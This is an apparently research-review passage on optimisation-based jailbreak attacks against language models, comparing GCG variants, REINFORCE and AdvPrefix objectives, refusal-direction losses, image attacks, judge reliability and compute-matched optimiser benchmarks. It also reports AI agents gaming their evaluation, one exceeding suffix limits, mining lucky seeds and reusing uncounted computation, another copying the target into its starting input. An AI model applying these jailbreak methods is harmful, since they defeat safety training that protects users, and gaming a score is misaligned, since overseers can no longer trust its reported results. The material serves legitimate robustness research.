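The idea of a consistent objective comes from research on image and audio classifiers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences with stronger attacks. Some earlier evaluations had failed because the attacker's loss was hard to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues describe a deeper problem, in which the loss is a poor proxy for success. An objective is consistent if improving it always makes the attack stronger. If the objective is inconsistent, an attack may fail even when it reaches the best possible value. They list five of the thirteen defences as examples.

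Let $a$ be the chance that the reply is harmful when it opens with the target sentence, and $b$ the chance when it does not. If both were fixed and $a$ was larger, every fall in the loss would make success more likely, and the target loss would be consistent. But the suffix stays in the prompt while the model writes the rest of its reply, so a token swap can change $a$ and $b$ as well as $P(T)$. In the invented example, $a$ is 0.02 under suffix A and 0.50 under suffix B.

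Even with fixed values, a perfect optimiser could only raise the chance of success to $a$. An inconsistent objective can still be useful when $a$ is high and varies little across suffixes.

### Scoring the whole reply

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks* comes from the group that developed the projected descent attack, and takes its name from a 1992 algorithm for reinforcement learning. It replaces the target loss with the expected score of the model's own replies. A judge model gives each reply a score $R(y)$ between 0 and 1, and the attack looks for the suffix that maximises

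$$J(s) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, s)\,R(y)$$

If $R(y)$ is the probability that $y$ is harmful, then $J(s)$ equals $P(\text{harm})$, and the objective is consistent by definition.

No attacker can sum over every possible reply, but a sample of replies is enough to estimate the gradient. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla p(y \mid q, s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(y)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid q, s)\bigr]$$

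Because the judge's score enters this formula only as a number, the attack needs no gradient from the judge or through the step that picks each token of the reply. It samples replies, scores them and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its score.

With few samples, this estimate is very noisy. If all the replies score between 0.5 and 0.6, for example, the formula raises the probability of every one of them, although only the differences show which replies to favour. The attack therefore subtracts a baseline from each score, namely the average score of the other replies. With $K$ replies, this leave-one-out estimate is

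$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Bigl[R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R(y_j)\Bigr]\nabla \log p(y_i \mid q, s)$$

Four replies with scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 get weights of 0.80, −0.13, −0.27 and −0.40. The attack makes the first reply more likely and the other three less likely. If the replies are independent samples, the baseline does not change the estimate on average, because the expected value of $\nabla \log p$ is zero. It equals the gradient of the total probability of all replies, which is always 1.

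A reply's log-probability is the negative of its target loss, so the new attack minimises a weighted sum of target losses. The targets include the model's own replies, and some weights are negative. Ordinary GCG is the special case in which the only reply is the target sentence and its weight is fixed.

Early in an attack on a well-trained model, nearly every sampled reply is a refusal with a score near zero, so the differences between scores contain almost no information. One of the researchers' two ways of dealing with this is to add a small constant to the baseline, which works like an imaginary extra reply with a low score. If all the real replies score zero, they fall below the baseline and the attack moves away from all of them.

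They also choose most of the replies instead of sampling them. The set contains the target sentence with a continuation, the model's greedy reply, one random reply, and the most likely harmful reply the attack has produced so far, if any. This biases the estimate but gives the search something to aim at from the start.

### What changes with the new objective

The researchers put this objective into GCG and projected descent, kept the other settings of both attacks, and tested them on 200 HarmBench requests.

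| Model | GCG, target loss | GCG, expected score | Projected descent, target loss | Projected descent, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

Success rose in all ten comparisons. The smallest gain, from 17% to 22% for projected descent on Llama 2, could be due to chance, since treating the two runs as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to 13 points for the gain. GCG gained 24 points on the same model, so the new objective can help there, but it helped projected descent little, if at all.

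In an ablation on Llama 3, most of the benefit came from including replies the model was already likely to write. GCG succeeded on 35% of requests when it used only the target sentence. Adding a random reply and extending the target sentence to a longer text made almost no difference. Also including the most likely harmful reply found so far raised success to 56%, and adding the greedy reply raised it to 73%.

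In another ablation, the researchers replaced GCG's shortlist with random swaps and used the new objective to pick the winner. This beat ordinary GCG by a large margin without using any gradient, so on this model the better selection rule made up for much worse candidates. Gradient shortlists still did better than random swaps, but the gradient of the old target loss was good enough for building them when the new objective was used to pick the winner.

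The researchers also followed the first 50 steps of one randomly chosen attack on Llama 3. At step 7, the random reply was harmful, and the attack added it to its set of targets. At step 17, the greedy reply also became harmful, and after that, random replies were harmful more often. The loss on the original target sentence fell at first, then rose once the greedy reply was harmful, so the later steps would have counted as worse in an attack that minimised only that loss. In this run, minimising the target loss conflicted with getting harmful replies, though a single run cannot show how often that happens. Some successful replies began with a refusal and answered the request later.

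The two versions of GCG differ in more than the loss, however. Once the greedy reply is harmful, the new version rejects any swap that would make the reply harmless again, and it returns the best suffix of the run instead of the last one. Part of the gain may therefore come from checking replies during the attack.

### Keeping an opening but choosing a better one

AdvPrefix, a method by Zhu and colleagues, keeps the target loss but replaces the target sentence. They argue that the standard sentence is misspecified, because harmless replies can begin with it, and overconstrained, because it forces every model into the same wording. Llama-3, for instance, usually starts its answers with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". Just dropping "Sure" from the target sentence gave lower final losses and higher success rates on that model.

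AdvPrefix chooses an opening for each model and request. Models without safety training write candidates, and the method scores each one on two criteria. The first is how often the attacked model goes on to give a complete, on-topic answer when the opening is already in place. The second is how likely the model is to produce the opening before any optimisation. The criteria often conflict, since longer openings tend to lead to better answers but are harder to elicit, so the method uses a weighted sum. It can also aim for several openings at once by minimising

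$$-\log \sum_{k} p(y^{(k)} \mid q, s)$$

where $y^{(k)}$ are the chosen openings and none of them is the start of another. The search can then concentrate on whichever opening is easiest to reach.

The most informative test varied the suffix length. A longer suffix gives the optimiser more tokens to change, and it led to lower final losses with both kinds of target. The table shows success rates for suffixes of 20 and 40 tokens, with one opening per request.

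| Model | Standard sentence, 20 → 40 tokens | AdvPrefix opening, 20 → 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 13.0% → 26.1% | 24.0% → 38.6% |
| Llama-3 | 12.8% → 16.4% | 54.6% → 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1 | 16.8% → 16.5% | 45.0% → 53.5% |
| Gemma-2 | 11.2% → 9.5% | 42.0% → 51.0% |

On the three newer models, stronger optimisation helped little or not at all with the standard target sentence but added 9 to 15 points with the better openings. On Llama-2, it helped with both. One would expect this if the choice of target limits attacks on the newer models and the search limits attacks on Llama-2.

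The relative importance of the two complaints differed between the models. On Gemma-2, with the shorter suffix, direct refusals rose from 4% to 17% under AdvPrefix. The whole gain came from better continuations, as incomplete replies fell from 17% to 6% and unfaithful ones from 68% to 35%. On Llama-3, refusals fell by 22 percentage points and incomplete replies by 18, so an easier opening and a better continuation contributed about equally.

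On Llama 3, the main problem seems to have been the particular target sentence rather than the practice of targeting an opening. In a comparison in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks*, GCG succeeded on 35% of requests with the standard sentence and 70% with AdvPrefix openings, close to the 73% from optimising the expected score.

Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, go further and change the target during the attack. In each round, the method samples replies from the model, uses a scoring model to pick one that is harmful and relevant, and minimises the target loss on that reply for a few steps. It then samples again, because the new suffix has changed what the model is likely to write. Xiu and colleagues report 100% success on 40 open models. But they count successes with the same kind of score that selects the targets, and the method also lengthens the suffix and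 adjusts the search when progress stalls, so we can't tell from this result how much changing the targets contributed.

### Removing constraints from the loss

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, divide the target loss into a useful part and two superfluous ones. Suppose that a jailbroken model opens its answer in its own words. Let $L_{\text{own}}$ be the loss on that actual opening, divided into the first few tokens (the head) and the remaining ones (the tail). Then

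$$L = \underbrace{(L - L_{\text{own}})}_{\text{response pattern}} + L_{\text{head}} + L_{\text{tail}}$$

If an attack has already succeeded with a loss of 3.0 on the target sentence and 0.3 on the model's own opening, the extra 2.7 measures only the difference in wording. The loss on the end of the target sentence penalises details such as a different line break or heading style, which do not affect whether the reply is harmful.

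Their measurements on Llama-3 fit this account. When the model answers harmless questions, its average loss on the first ten tokens of its own response is between 0.04 and 0.24. GCG's loss on the target sentence stayed well above that range even after the attack had jailbroken the model, so the model was still producing wording that was less probable for it than its usual answers.

Yang and colleagues removed the response pattern term by telling the model in the prompt how to begin, so that its own opening matched the target. They removed the tail by computing the loss on only the first few tokens. They then removed each constraint separately. For every attack, they optimised one piece of text on 20 requests and tested it on 200. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

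| Constraints removed | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% ± 27.6 | 50.8% ± 14.7 |
| Tail | 25.8% ± 19.6 | 20.7% ± 7.6 |
| Response pattern | 51.0% ± 25.3 | 81.7% ± 1.2 |
| Both | 85.2% ± 0.3 | 77.8% ± 1.5 |

Removing only the tail did not help on Llama-3 and cut success by 30 points on Llama-2. This is probably because a few agreeable tokens do not tie the reply to the request, the problem that led Zou and colleagues to reject one-word targets. Once the prompt specifies the opening, the later tokens matter less. Removing both constraints also made the attack on Llama-3 far more reliable, with almost the same result in every run.

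Some of the gain comes from telling the model how to begin its reply, which can make it more compliant by itself, rather than from a better loss. But the new prompts also worked better on models that the attack had not used for optimisation. For prompts found on Llama-3, average success on seven other models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to removing wording preferences that differ between models.

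### Aiming at the refusal mechanism

*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* drops the target sentence and aims at the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Earlier research had found that refusal in many chat models depends largely on a single direction among these numbers. To find it, one subtracts the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. If $h$ is the activation at some layer and position and $\hat d$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, the attack minimises

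$$(h \cdot \hat d)^2$$

which is zero when the activation has no component along that direction. The researchers tried five versions. One covers a single layer and position, one pushes the component below zero, and the others average over all positions, all layers or both.

After 200 steps on Llama-2-7B, the suffix from the broadest version produced replies with none of the listed refusal phrases on 91% of new requests, compared with 76% for GCG. Only 1% of the same attacks succeeded according to HarmBench's judge, which assesses the content of the reply. None of the five versions exceeded 4% by this measure, and GCG scored 0%. Even without an attack, 39% of replies passed the phrase check, so it is very lenient.

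The researchers also removed the refusal direction inside the model at every layer, which sets the broadest version of the loss to exactly zero. HarmBench's judge then counted 62% of replies as harmful. By contrast, when Zhu and colleagues set the target loss to zero by writing the opening into the reply, most attacks still failed. The activation loss may therefore be a reasonable goal that 200 steps of token search could not reach, even though the earlier results make it look like another inconsistent objective. It's also possible that a suffix can lower the loss without disabling refusal the way removing the direction does. The success rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

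### Images as a partial control

An attack that changes only an image's pixels has no tokens to round, so a rounding gap cannot explain its failures. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised a single image on a small set of requests and tested it on other requests. They compared the usual target loss with a semantic loss that gives credit for words similar in meaning to the target.

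At each position, the semantic loss averages the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. It then measures the angle between this average and a blend of the embeddings of the current and later target tokens. A model that puts its probability on a close synonym gets a low semantic loss but a high target loss.

On the model used for optimisation, the semantic loss raised success from 72.4% to 81.6% on a set of requests called SafeBench, and from 57.7% to 72.7% on AdvBench. The choice of loss can therefore affect success even when no rounding is involved.

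The control is only partial, for two reasons. The semantic loss still starts from a target sentence, so the experiment tests whether the exact wording matters, not whether an opening is the right goal. Cui and colleagues also found that the semantic loss varied more smoothly as the image changed, while the target loss had sharp jumps and scattered minima. Part of the gain may therefore come from easier optimisation rather than a better goal.

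### What the new objectives inherit

Defenders of the target sentence can reply that its replacements also have weaknesses. An attack that maximises a judge's score also exploits the judge's mistakes. In Zhu and colleagues' hand-labelled replies from Gemma-2, about 10% of attacks had succeeded, but existing judges gave rates as high as nearly 40%. They were especially likely to count incomplete or sarcastic replies as successes. HarmBench's judge was one of the less accurate ones, and the REINFORCE version of GCG uses it both to guide the attack and to measure its success.

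The researchers print randomly chosen replies that the judge counted as successes. One opens by advising the user to avoid illegal downloads, and another turns the request into an allegory. The researchers say they saw no systematic problem in these samples, but the judge's mistakes could still inflate the success rates.

Projected descent is a fairer test because it used a smaller HarmBench judge during the attack and a different one afterwards. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the first judge classified 96% of the replies as harmful, while the second classified 70% of the same replies as harmful. When the model wrote longer replies, the second judge's figure was 82%, compared with 56% for the target loss. Part of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the first judge, but most of the improvement over the target loss remained. However, the two judges come from the same project and may share some errors.

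The choice of judge matters just as much in *NonTextual Target Attack*, where Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use no target sentence. Their method first adjusts a numerical representation of the reply until a safety classifier rates it unsafe, then adjusts the suffix so that the attacked model's output moves in the same direction. They prove that solving these two problems in turn also solves the original one, but only if prompts and replies are continuous, so the proof doesn't cover the rounding gap.

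On Llama 3, HarmBench's judge put their success rate at 97% and GCG's at 24%. Three general-purpose models judged the same comparison very differently:

| Judge | NonTextual Target Attack | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 97% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 44% |

Every judge ranks the new attack higher, but its lead ranges from 73 points to 12 depending on the judge. With 100 requests, chance could explain a 12-point gap.

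Even with a perfect judge, the REINFORCE attack would only approximate a consistent objective, because it uses at most four replies, most of which are not random samples, and their weights change from step to step. The researchers acknowledge that the loss is "not strictly consistent" and use a separate measure to choose the final suffix.

Generating and scoring replies takes time. In tests, an average step took 9.4 times as long as an ordinary GCG step and 33.3 times as long as an ordinary step of projected descent. AdvPrefix barely changes the time per step, but finding its openings took about five minutes per request on two high-end graphics processors. An attacker can reuse the openings for later attacks on the same model.

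Most of the replacements also keep some form of target sentence. AdvPrefix, Xiu and colleagues' method and *Guiding not Forcing* all minimise the loss on a chosen text. The REINFORCE attack includes the target sentence among its replies and gives it a score of at least 0.5, even if the judge would score it zero, because the search might otherwise have no harmful reply to start from. The choice of sentence still affects the attack's success, which rose from 73% to 81% on Llama 3 when it started from AdvPrefix openings.

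## How optimisers compare when each gets the same compute

A jailbreak success rate depends on the target sentence, the model's safety training and the judge as well as on the optimiser. To compare optimisers alone, *Claudini* gave each attack the same amount of computation to make the model output a string of ten random tokens, and scored the attacks only by the loss on that string.

### Why random strings isolate the optimiser

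The search is easier when the target is an ordinary sentence. Replies often begin with "Sure, here is", so an attack can make that opening more likely by changing the tone or topic of the prompt. Text the model has memorised can be even easier to produce. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues added two optimised tokens to a request for a famous quote, and Llama-2 recited a complete quotation. They did not find such short prompts for text that appeared online after a model's training.

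A random string has no tone or topic, has no source in the training data, and contains nothing to refuse. No answer has to follow it, so a harmless continuation cannot make a low-loss attack fail.

*Claudini* used only a fifteen-token suffix and the chat markers as input. It stripped 33 published attacks of the parts that serve only jailbreaking, such as penalties on refusals and scores from a judge. An attack that relies on those parts can therefore do badly in this comparison and still be a good jailbreak.

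Each run had a budget of $10^{17}$ floating-point operations. By the usual estimate, a forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token, and a backward pass takes four. With 7 billion parameters and 25 tokens of suffix and target, the budget allows about 286,000 forward passes. GCG could take roughly 570 steps with 500 candidates per step, while a relaxed attack with one starting point could take about 71,000 steps, checking the rounded suffix at each one.

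The compute accounting follows *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), which also counts the computation of any helper models and judges. This measure can still miss the work of finding a jailbreak, because an attack that looks up a ready-made one uses no operations.

### How much loss better optimisation removes

In the main run of *Claudini*, an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, read the existing attacks and their results, wrote a new optimiser, ran it, and used the outcome to design the next one. It did this 100 times. For comparison, the researchers tuned 25 of the published attacks with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, using 100 trials for each attack.

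The table shows losses on Qwen-2.5-7B. The agent and Optuna could see the results on the training targets but not on the held-out ones.

| Attack | Training loss | Held-out loss | Typical probability per held-out token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest published attack | 3.78 | 4.02 | 2% |
| The same attack after tuning | 1.70 | 2.45 | 9% |
| Best Claude-designed method | 0.12 | 0.26 | 77% |

The probabilities treat each loss as an average per token. The paper's formula sums the loss over tokens, but the published figures are almost certainly averages. Guessing evenly among Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would give a summed loss of about 104 for ten tokens, while the weakest attacks on that model ended near 14. An average loss of 0.26 per token gives the whole ten-token string a typical probability of about 7%. The losses varied a lot between targets (standard deviation 0.4), so the method probably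 forced many strings reliably and failed on a few.

The strongest published attack comes from *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*. *Claudini* calls it I-GCG, a name that Jia and colleagues use for a different attack. Each layer of the model adds its result to its input, so GCG's gradient flows back both through the layer's calculation and directly past it. The attack shrinks the part that passes through the calculation, which gives the direct path more influence.

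On Qwen, then, better optimisation removed most of the loss that published attacks had left. The advantage was much smaller on other models:

| Model | GCG | GCG after tuning | Best published attack, tuned or not | Best Claude-designed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 5.32 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 3.55 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 1.68 | 0.27 | 1.41 |
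| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 2.72 | 2.01 | 0.77 |

The fourth column favours the published attacks, because it shows the best one for each model. A fairer comparison uses the same attack on all five models. The Claude-designed method had an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned attack. On Llama-2, however, the Claude-designed method did worse than ordinary GCG, and tuned GCG had the lowest loss. On Gemma-2-2B, ADC with its original settings had the lowest loss, even though the Claude-designed method is a modified version of ADC.

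### Published improvements at equal compute

The same experiment puts several earlier changes to GCG on an equal footing. These are held-out losses with the original settings:

| Change to GCG | Llama-2-7B | Mean of five models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| Momentum | 3.42 | 3.85 |
| Best single swaps combined | 3.56 | 3.88 |
| Direction ranked before step size | 3.84 | 3.26 |
| Positions chosen by slope, several swaps at once | 5.39 | 5.18 |
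| Penalty on distant tokens | 12.38 | 10.83 |

The optimisers rank differently here than in the jailbreak experiments. Momentum had added only one successful jailbreak out of 50 requests on Llama-2, but here it lowered the loss about as much as combining swaps did. MAGIC, which chooses positions by slope, had raised jailbreak success by 20 points but ended with a higher loss than GCG. Among the relaxed attacks, Regularized Relaxation had jailbroken every model more often than projected descent in Chacko and colleagues' comparison, but here it averaged a loss of 16.48, against 4.44 for projected descent. Some of these reversals may come from differences in implementation, but they also suggest that an attack can be good at jailbreaking without being good at forcing an exact string.

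Tuning lowered ordinary GCG's average from 4.43 to 3.26. This matches the best change in the table, TAO-Attack's ranking by direction, which used its original settings and got slightly worse after tuning, at 3.46. When a new attack beats an untuned GCG, the reason may therefore be better settings.

### Tuning that fits only the training targets

Optuna kept lowering the training loss after the held-out loss had stopped improving. For the strongest published attack, the gap between the two losses grew from 0.24 before tuning to 0.75 afterwards. This is overfitting, since with many trials and few targets, some settings look good because they happen to suit those particular targets.

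An attack's settings can also fit one model too closely. The researchers tuned every attack on Qwen, which lowered ADC's loss there from 8.62 to 5.24. On each of the other four models, the tuned version did worse than the original, and its average loss rose from 4.47 to 6.03. Tuning improved GCG on all five models, so its settings seem to depend less on the model. The agent had an advantage here because the researchers moved it from Qwen to Llama-2 and then to Gemma-7B when its progress slowed.

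Agents can also overfit by exploiting the scoring. In a separate run against a safety classifier, Claude began to do this after it ran out of real improvements. It searched for lucky random seeds, lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, and started each run from the best suffix of the previous one, so later runs benefited from computation that did not count towards their budgets. The training loss fell to 0.03, but the gains did not carry over to held-out targets.

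### What helped and what hurt

Most of the agent's progress came from combining published methods. Its sixth version combined ADC, which gradually narrows blends of tokens to single tokens, with the gradient scaling from the strongest published attack. This version already beat every tuned attack on Qwen. The table gives the lowest training loss on Qwen for several kinds of change, and the number of further versions that changed only the settings.

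| Method | Lowest loss | Further versions |
|---|---|---|
| GCG with several published additions and several starts | 5.24 | 1 |
| GCG with fewer additions and one start | 4.15 | 1 |
| Projected descent with gradient scaling | 8.66 | 0 |
| ADC with gradient scaling | 0.54 | 7 |
| ADC with losses summed over starts | 9.11 | 3 |
| ADC with summed losses and gradient scaling | 0.12 | 46 |
| ADC with signed gradient steps | 10.65 | 0 |
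| ADC, replacing the worst start with a copy of the best | 1.57 | 0 |

Adding more techniques did not reliably help. The first version of GCG, which had the most additions, did worse than the simpler version. Gradient scaling worked well with ADC but not with projected descent.

ADC optimises several starts at once and normally averages their losses, so adding starts shrinks the gradient for each one. Summing the losses avoids this, but it has the same effect as a larger step size. The drop from 9.11 to 0.12 must therefore come from the gradient scaling and the new settings.

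The last column matters for judging the failures because the agent tried 46 further versions of its best method and none of the method with signed steps. Signed steps might have done much better if the agent had tried as many versions of them. Choosing the best of many versions also favours versions that scored well by luck.

The agent depended heavily on earlier work. When it began with only GCG and internet access, its best training loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12. In a separate run, another model, Kimi K2.6, found the same combination of ADC and gradient scaling and reached a held-out loss of 0.24. The researchers suspect this combination is a local optimum in the space of attacks, which the agents found easily and then struggled to improve on.

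### Perturbation and restarts

Once changes to the settings stopped helping, the agent added ways to escape local minima. One version replaced some tokens at random whenever a start had stopped improving for a while. Another returned to the best relaxed solution found so far and perturbed that. Their lowest training losses on Qwen were 0.37 and 0.90, both higher than the 0.12 the agent had already reached without perturbation.

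Perturbation looks more useful in the second run against the safety classifier. The best method from that run repeatedly changed a few tokens of its best suffix and resumed the search from there, making smaller changes as the budget ran out. But it also combined single-token swaps, much as Jia and colleagues do, and the researchers do not separate the effects of the two techniques.

Restarts have stronger support from jailbreak experiments. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, replaced one run of 500 updates with several short runs, then spent the remaining updates on the most promising suffixes. This raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2 from 43.7% to 78.7%. They optimised one suffix on 20 requests and tested it on 200, repeating the experiment three times.

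Part of that gain comes from how the method chooses suffixes. It prefers suffixes that reach a low loss on many requests, with extra weight on the hardest half of the requests. A plain average can hide a few requests on which the attack has made no progress. Success was 55.0% when Xiao and colleagues used this rule only to choose which runs to continue, and 65.2% when they used it only to choose the final suffix.

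Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of short runs while keeping the total at 500 updates. Several runs generally did better than one, but success on other models did not keep rising as they added more. This is expected with a fixed budget, because each extra run leaves fewer updates for improving the good suffixes. They also report that the search time fell from 471 to 195 minutes. Since the number of updates did not change, the time saving must come from something else, such as running several searches in parallel.

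### The shortcut in the starting input

In *Claudini*, GPT-5.5, working in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, found within eight attempts that the fifteen-token suffix had room for the whole ten-token target. It wrote an optimiser that put the target in the starting suffix. Language models are good at repeating text from their input, so the search began close to a solution. The held-out loss was 0.04, lower than that of any real optimiser in the comparison.

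The researchers chose random targets because they are incompressible, and argued that any successful method would have to optimise the loss. But incompressibility rules out only prompts shorter than the target. Schwarzschild and colleagues had met the same problem when defining memorisation, because a model can appear to have memorised any text if the prompt may contain that text and an instruction to repeat it.

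A suffix shorter than the target would prevent the optimiser from copying the whole target into it, but would make the test almost impossible to pass. Under greedy decoding, each suffix produces one reply. With Llama-2's vocabulary there are $32{,}000^{9}$ suffixes of nine tokens and $32{,}000^{10}$ targets of ten, so at most one target in 32,000 has a nine-token suffix that produces it. The suffix therefore has to be about as long as the target or longer, which makes copying possible.

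The researchers told GPT-5.5 not to use the trick and left the version that used it out of the main comparison. GPT-5.5's best method without the trick had a held-out loss of 2.10.

The researchers then tested the methods on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model is processing. The target model, Meta-SecAlign-70B, was specially trained to ignore such instructions. The attack had to make it output one fixed word instead of doing the user's task. The best methods from Claude and Kimi succeeded on all 50 test cases, GPT-5.5's best ordinary method on 92%, and the best tuned published attack on 82%. The shortcut version did worse than the tuned attack. In the examples shown in the paper, the injected text already contains the target word and an order to print it, so another copy in the suffix would add little.

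These success rates may include suffixes that no one could type, because the researchers did not apply the retokenization check.

The shortcut does show that suffixes with a very low loss exist for the held-out strings on Qwen. The published attacks had losses of 4 and above on that model, so they failed to find suffixes that exist. Attacks failed in the same way on Carlini and colleagues' test problems, which all had known solutions.

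### Simulated annealing

Another way to escape from local minima is to accept a worse suffix now and then. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, did this by adding simulated annealing to GCG. Their version draws tokens for the shortlist at random, favouring those with low slopes, and then chooses among the measured candidates with probability

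$$P(s_b) = \frac{e^{-\Delta_b/T}}{\sum_m e^{-\Delta_m/T}}$$

where $\Delta_b$ is the difference between a candidate's loss and the lowest loss in the group, and $T$ is the temperature. In the invented example, the four measured suffixes have losses of 1.10, 1.40, 1.90 and 2.30. At a temperature of 0.3, the attack would choose them with probabilities of 69%, 25%, 5% and 1%. Ordinary GCG would always take the first.

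On Llama-3.2-1B, annealing raised the success rate from 68.7% to 73.6% when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as harmful. With GPT-4o as the judge, the success rate fell from 39.9% to 37.8%. Neither change is much larger than the reported standard deviations. A higher temperature lowered the success rate under GPT-4o to 31.8%.

Even that higher temperature was only 1% of the current loss. At a loss of 1.10, the temperature is 0.011, and the chance of accepting the suffix with a loss of 1.40 would be about one in a trillion. The attack could choose between suffixes with nearly equal losses but would almost never accept a clearly worse one, so the experiment hardly tests whether accepting larger increases in loss helps.

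*Claudini* found the annealed version much weaker than GCG on random targets, with an average loss of 9.95 against 4.43. The comparison does not show whether the random shortlist or the random choice of suffix caused the higher loss.

### Whether larger models are harder to search

Tan and colleagues also ran ordinary GCG on three models and found that success fell as size increased. These are the rates according to GPT-4o:

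| Model | Safety test requests | Harmful coding requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.0% | 12.3% |

They suggest that larger models have more complex loss landscapes, in which low points are harder to find. But they report no losses, so it is unclear whether the search failed to find a low loss or found one and the model still gave no harmful answer. The second is a serious possibility for GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers and can judge the request harmful as it does so.

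The models differ in training method as well as size, since they come from three developers. On coding requests, the gap between the two smaller models nearly disappears, which suggests that the gap comes from what each developer trained its model to refuse.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) provides a better test because it compares models within the same family. The researchers ran GCG on Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, trained to classify text but not to resist attacks. On film reviews, success fell from nearly 100% on the smallest model to below 20% on the largest. On spam detection, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to attack. On a task comparing word lengths, size made no apparent difference.

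Larger Pythia models needed more attack steps to reach a given success rate, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed about the same number. Attacking a larger Qwen model therefore took more compute per step, but the search was not clearly harder. Comparing models at equal compute mixes these two effects, because a model with 2 billion parameters gets about 3.5 times as many steps as one with 7 billion.

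When Howe and colleagues attacked chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful requests, resistance improved with each increase in model size. They attribute this to safety training, because when they trained classifiers to resist attacks, the larger ones learned more from each example. Training can also make the search harder when model size is fixed. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found that GCG needed longer suffixes and more steps on the same models after they were trained against attacks.

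Other results are also hard to reconcile with a simple effect of model size. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, suffixes became less effective on larger Gemma 3 models, and the researchers suggest that those models may spread refusal over more internal directions. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) reports 89.58% success for a suffix attack on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, although the goal was to sway a group of AI agents. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, attacked the continuous vectors inside models instead of their tokens. The number of input bits needed to control one output bit stayed between about 16 and 25 for models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

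The term "loss landscape" can also refer to the effect of changing a model's weights, whereas an attacker changes only the input. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that larger models have wider basins, but it appears to describe how performance changes when someone alters the weights.

A proper test of the claim would measure the loss and its gradient during the attack. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026) did this for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. A short GCG-style attack failed on them even though their gradients were at least as large as those of ordinary models. The loss fluctuated from step to step because the gradient depended on which tokens the model had randomly masked. These measurements show that the problem was the gradient's direction, which Tan and colleagues' success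 rates could not have revealed.

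## Whether lower loss on real tokens predicts success

If an attack finds a suffix of real tokens, which needs no rounding, a low enough target loss guarantees how the model's reply will begin but nothing about the rest of the reply.

### What a low loss guarantees

If the summed loss is below $\ln 2$, about 0.693, greedy decoding always produces the target sentence, because each of its tokens has a probability above one half.

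For an average loss over a target of $H$ tokens, the limit is $\ln 2 / H$, which is about 0.069 for ten tokens, 0.035 for twenty and 0.017 for forty. If only the summed loss is known, its limit cannot be higher than $\ln 2$. At a summed loss of 0.70, for example, the entire loss could fall on the first token, which would then have a probability of 0.497, and a refusal word could have the remaining 0.503.

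A suffix can also work when its summed loss is far above the limit. If each of twenty target tokens has a probability of 0.51, the summed loss is 13.5, yet greedy decoding produces the whole target. The largest loss on any single token is therefore a better guide than the sum. If it is below $\ln 2$, greedy decoding produces the target regardless of its length.

The guarantee holds only for the exact computation that measured the loss. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes a contest whose organisers hid trigger phrases in language models and asked entrants to find inputs that produced given strings. The team's inputs produced every string on its own system, but the official scores were 97% and 98%. The team attributes the gap to 16-bit arithmetic, whose small errors changed with the number of prompts processed at once.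 Such errors can change the reply when two tokens have almost the same probability.

In the contest's other task, the team attacked Llama-2 models tuned for safety. The models often went back to refusing after a forced opening. In one example, the model promised to help, said the promise was a joke and then declined. Sometimes a model refused even after it had started on the task.

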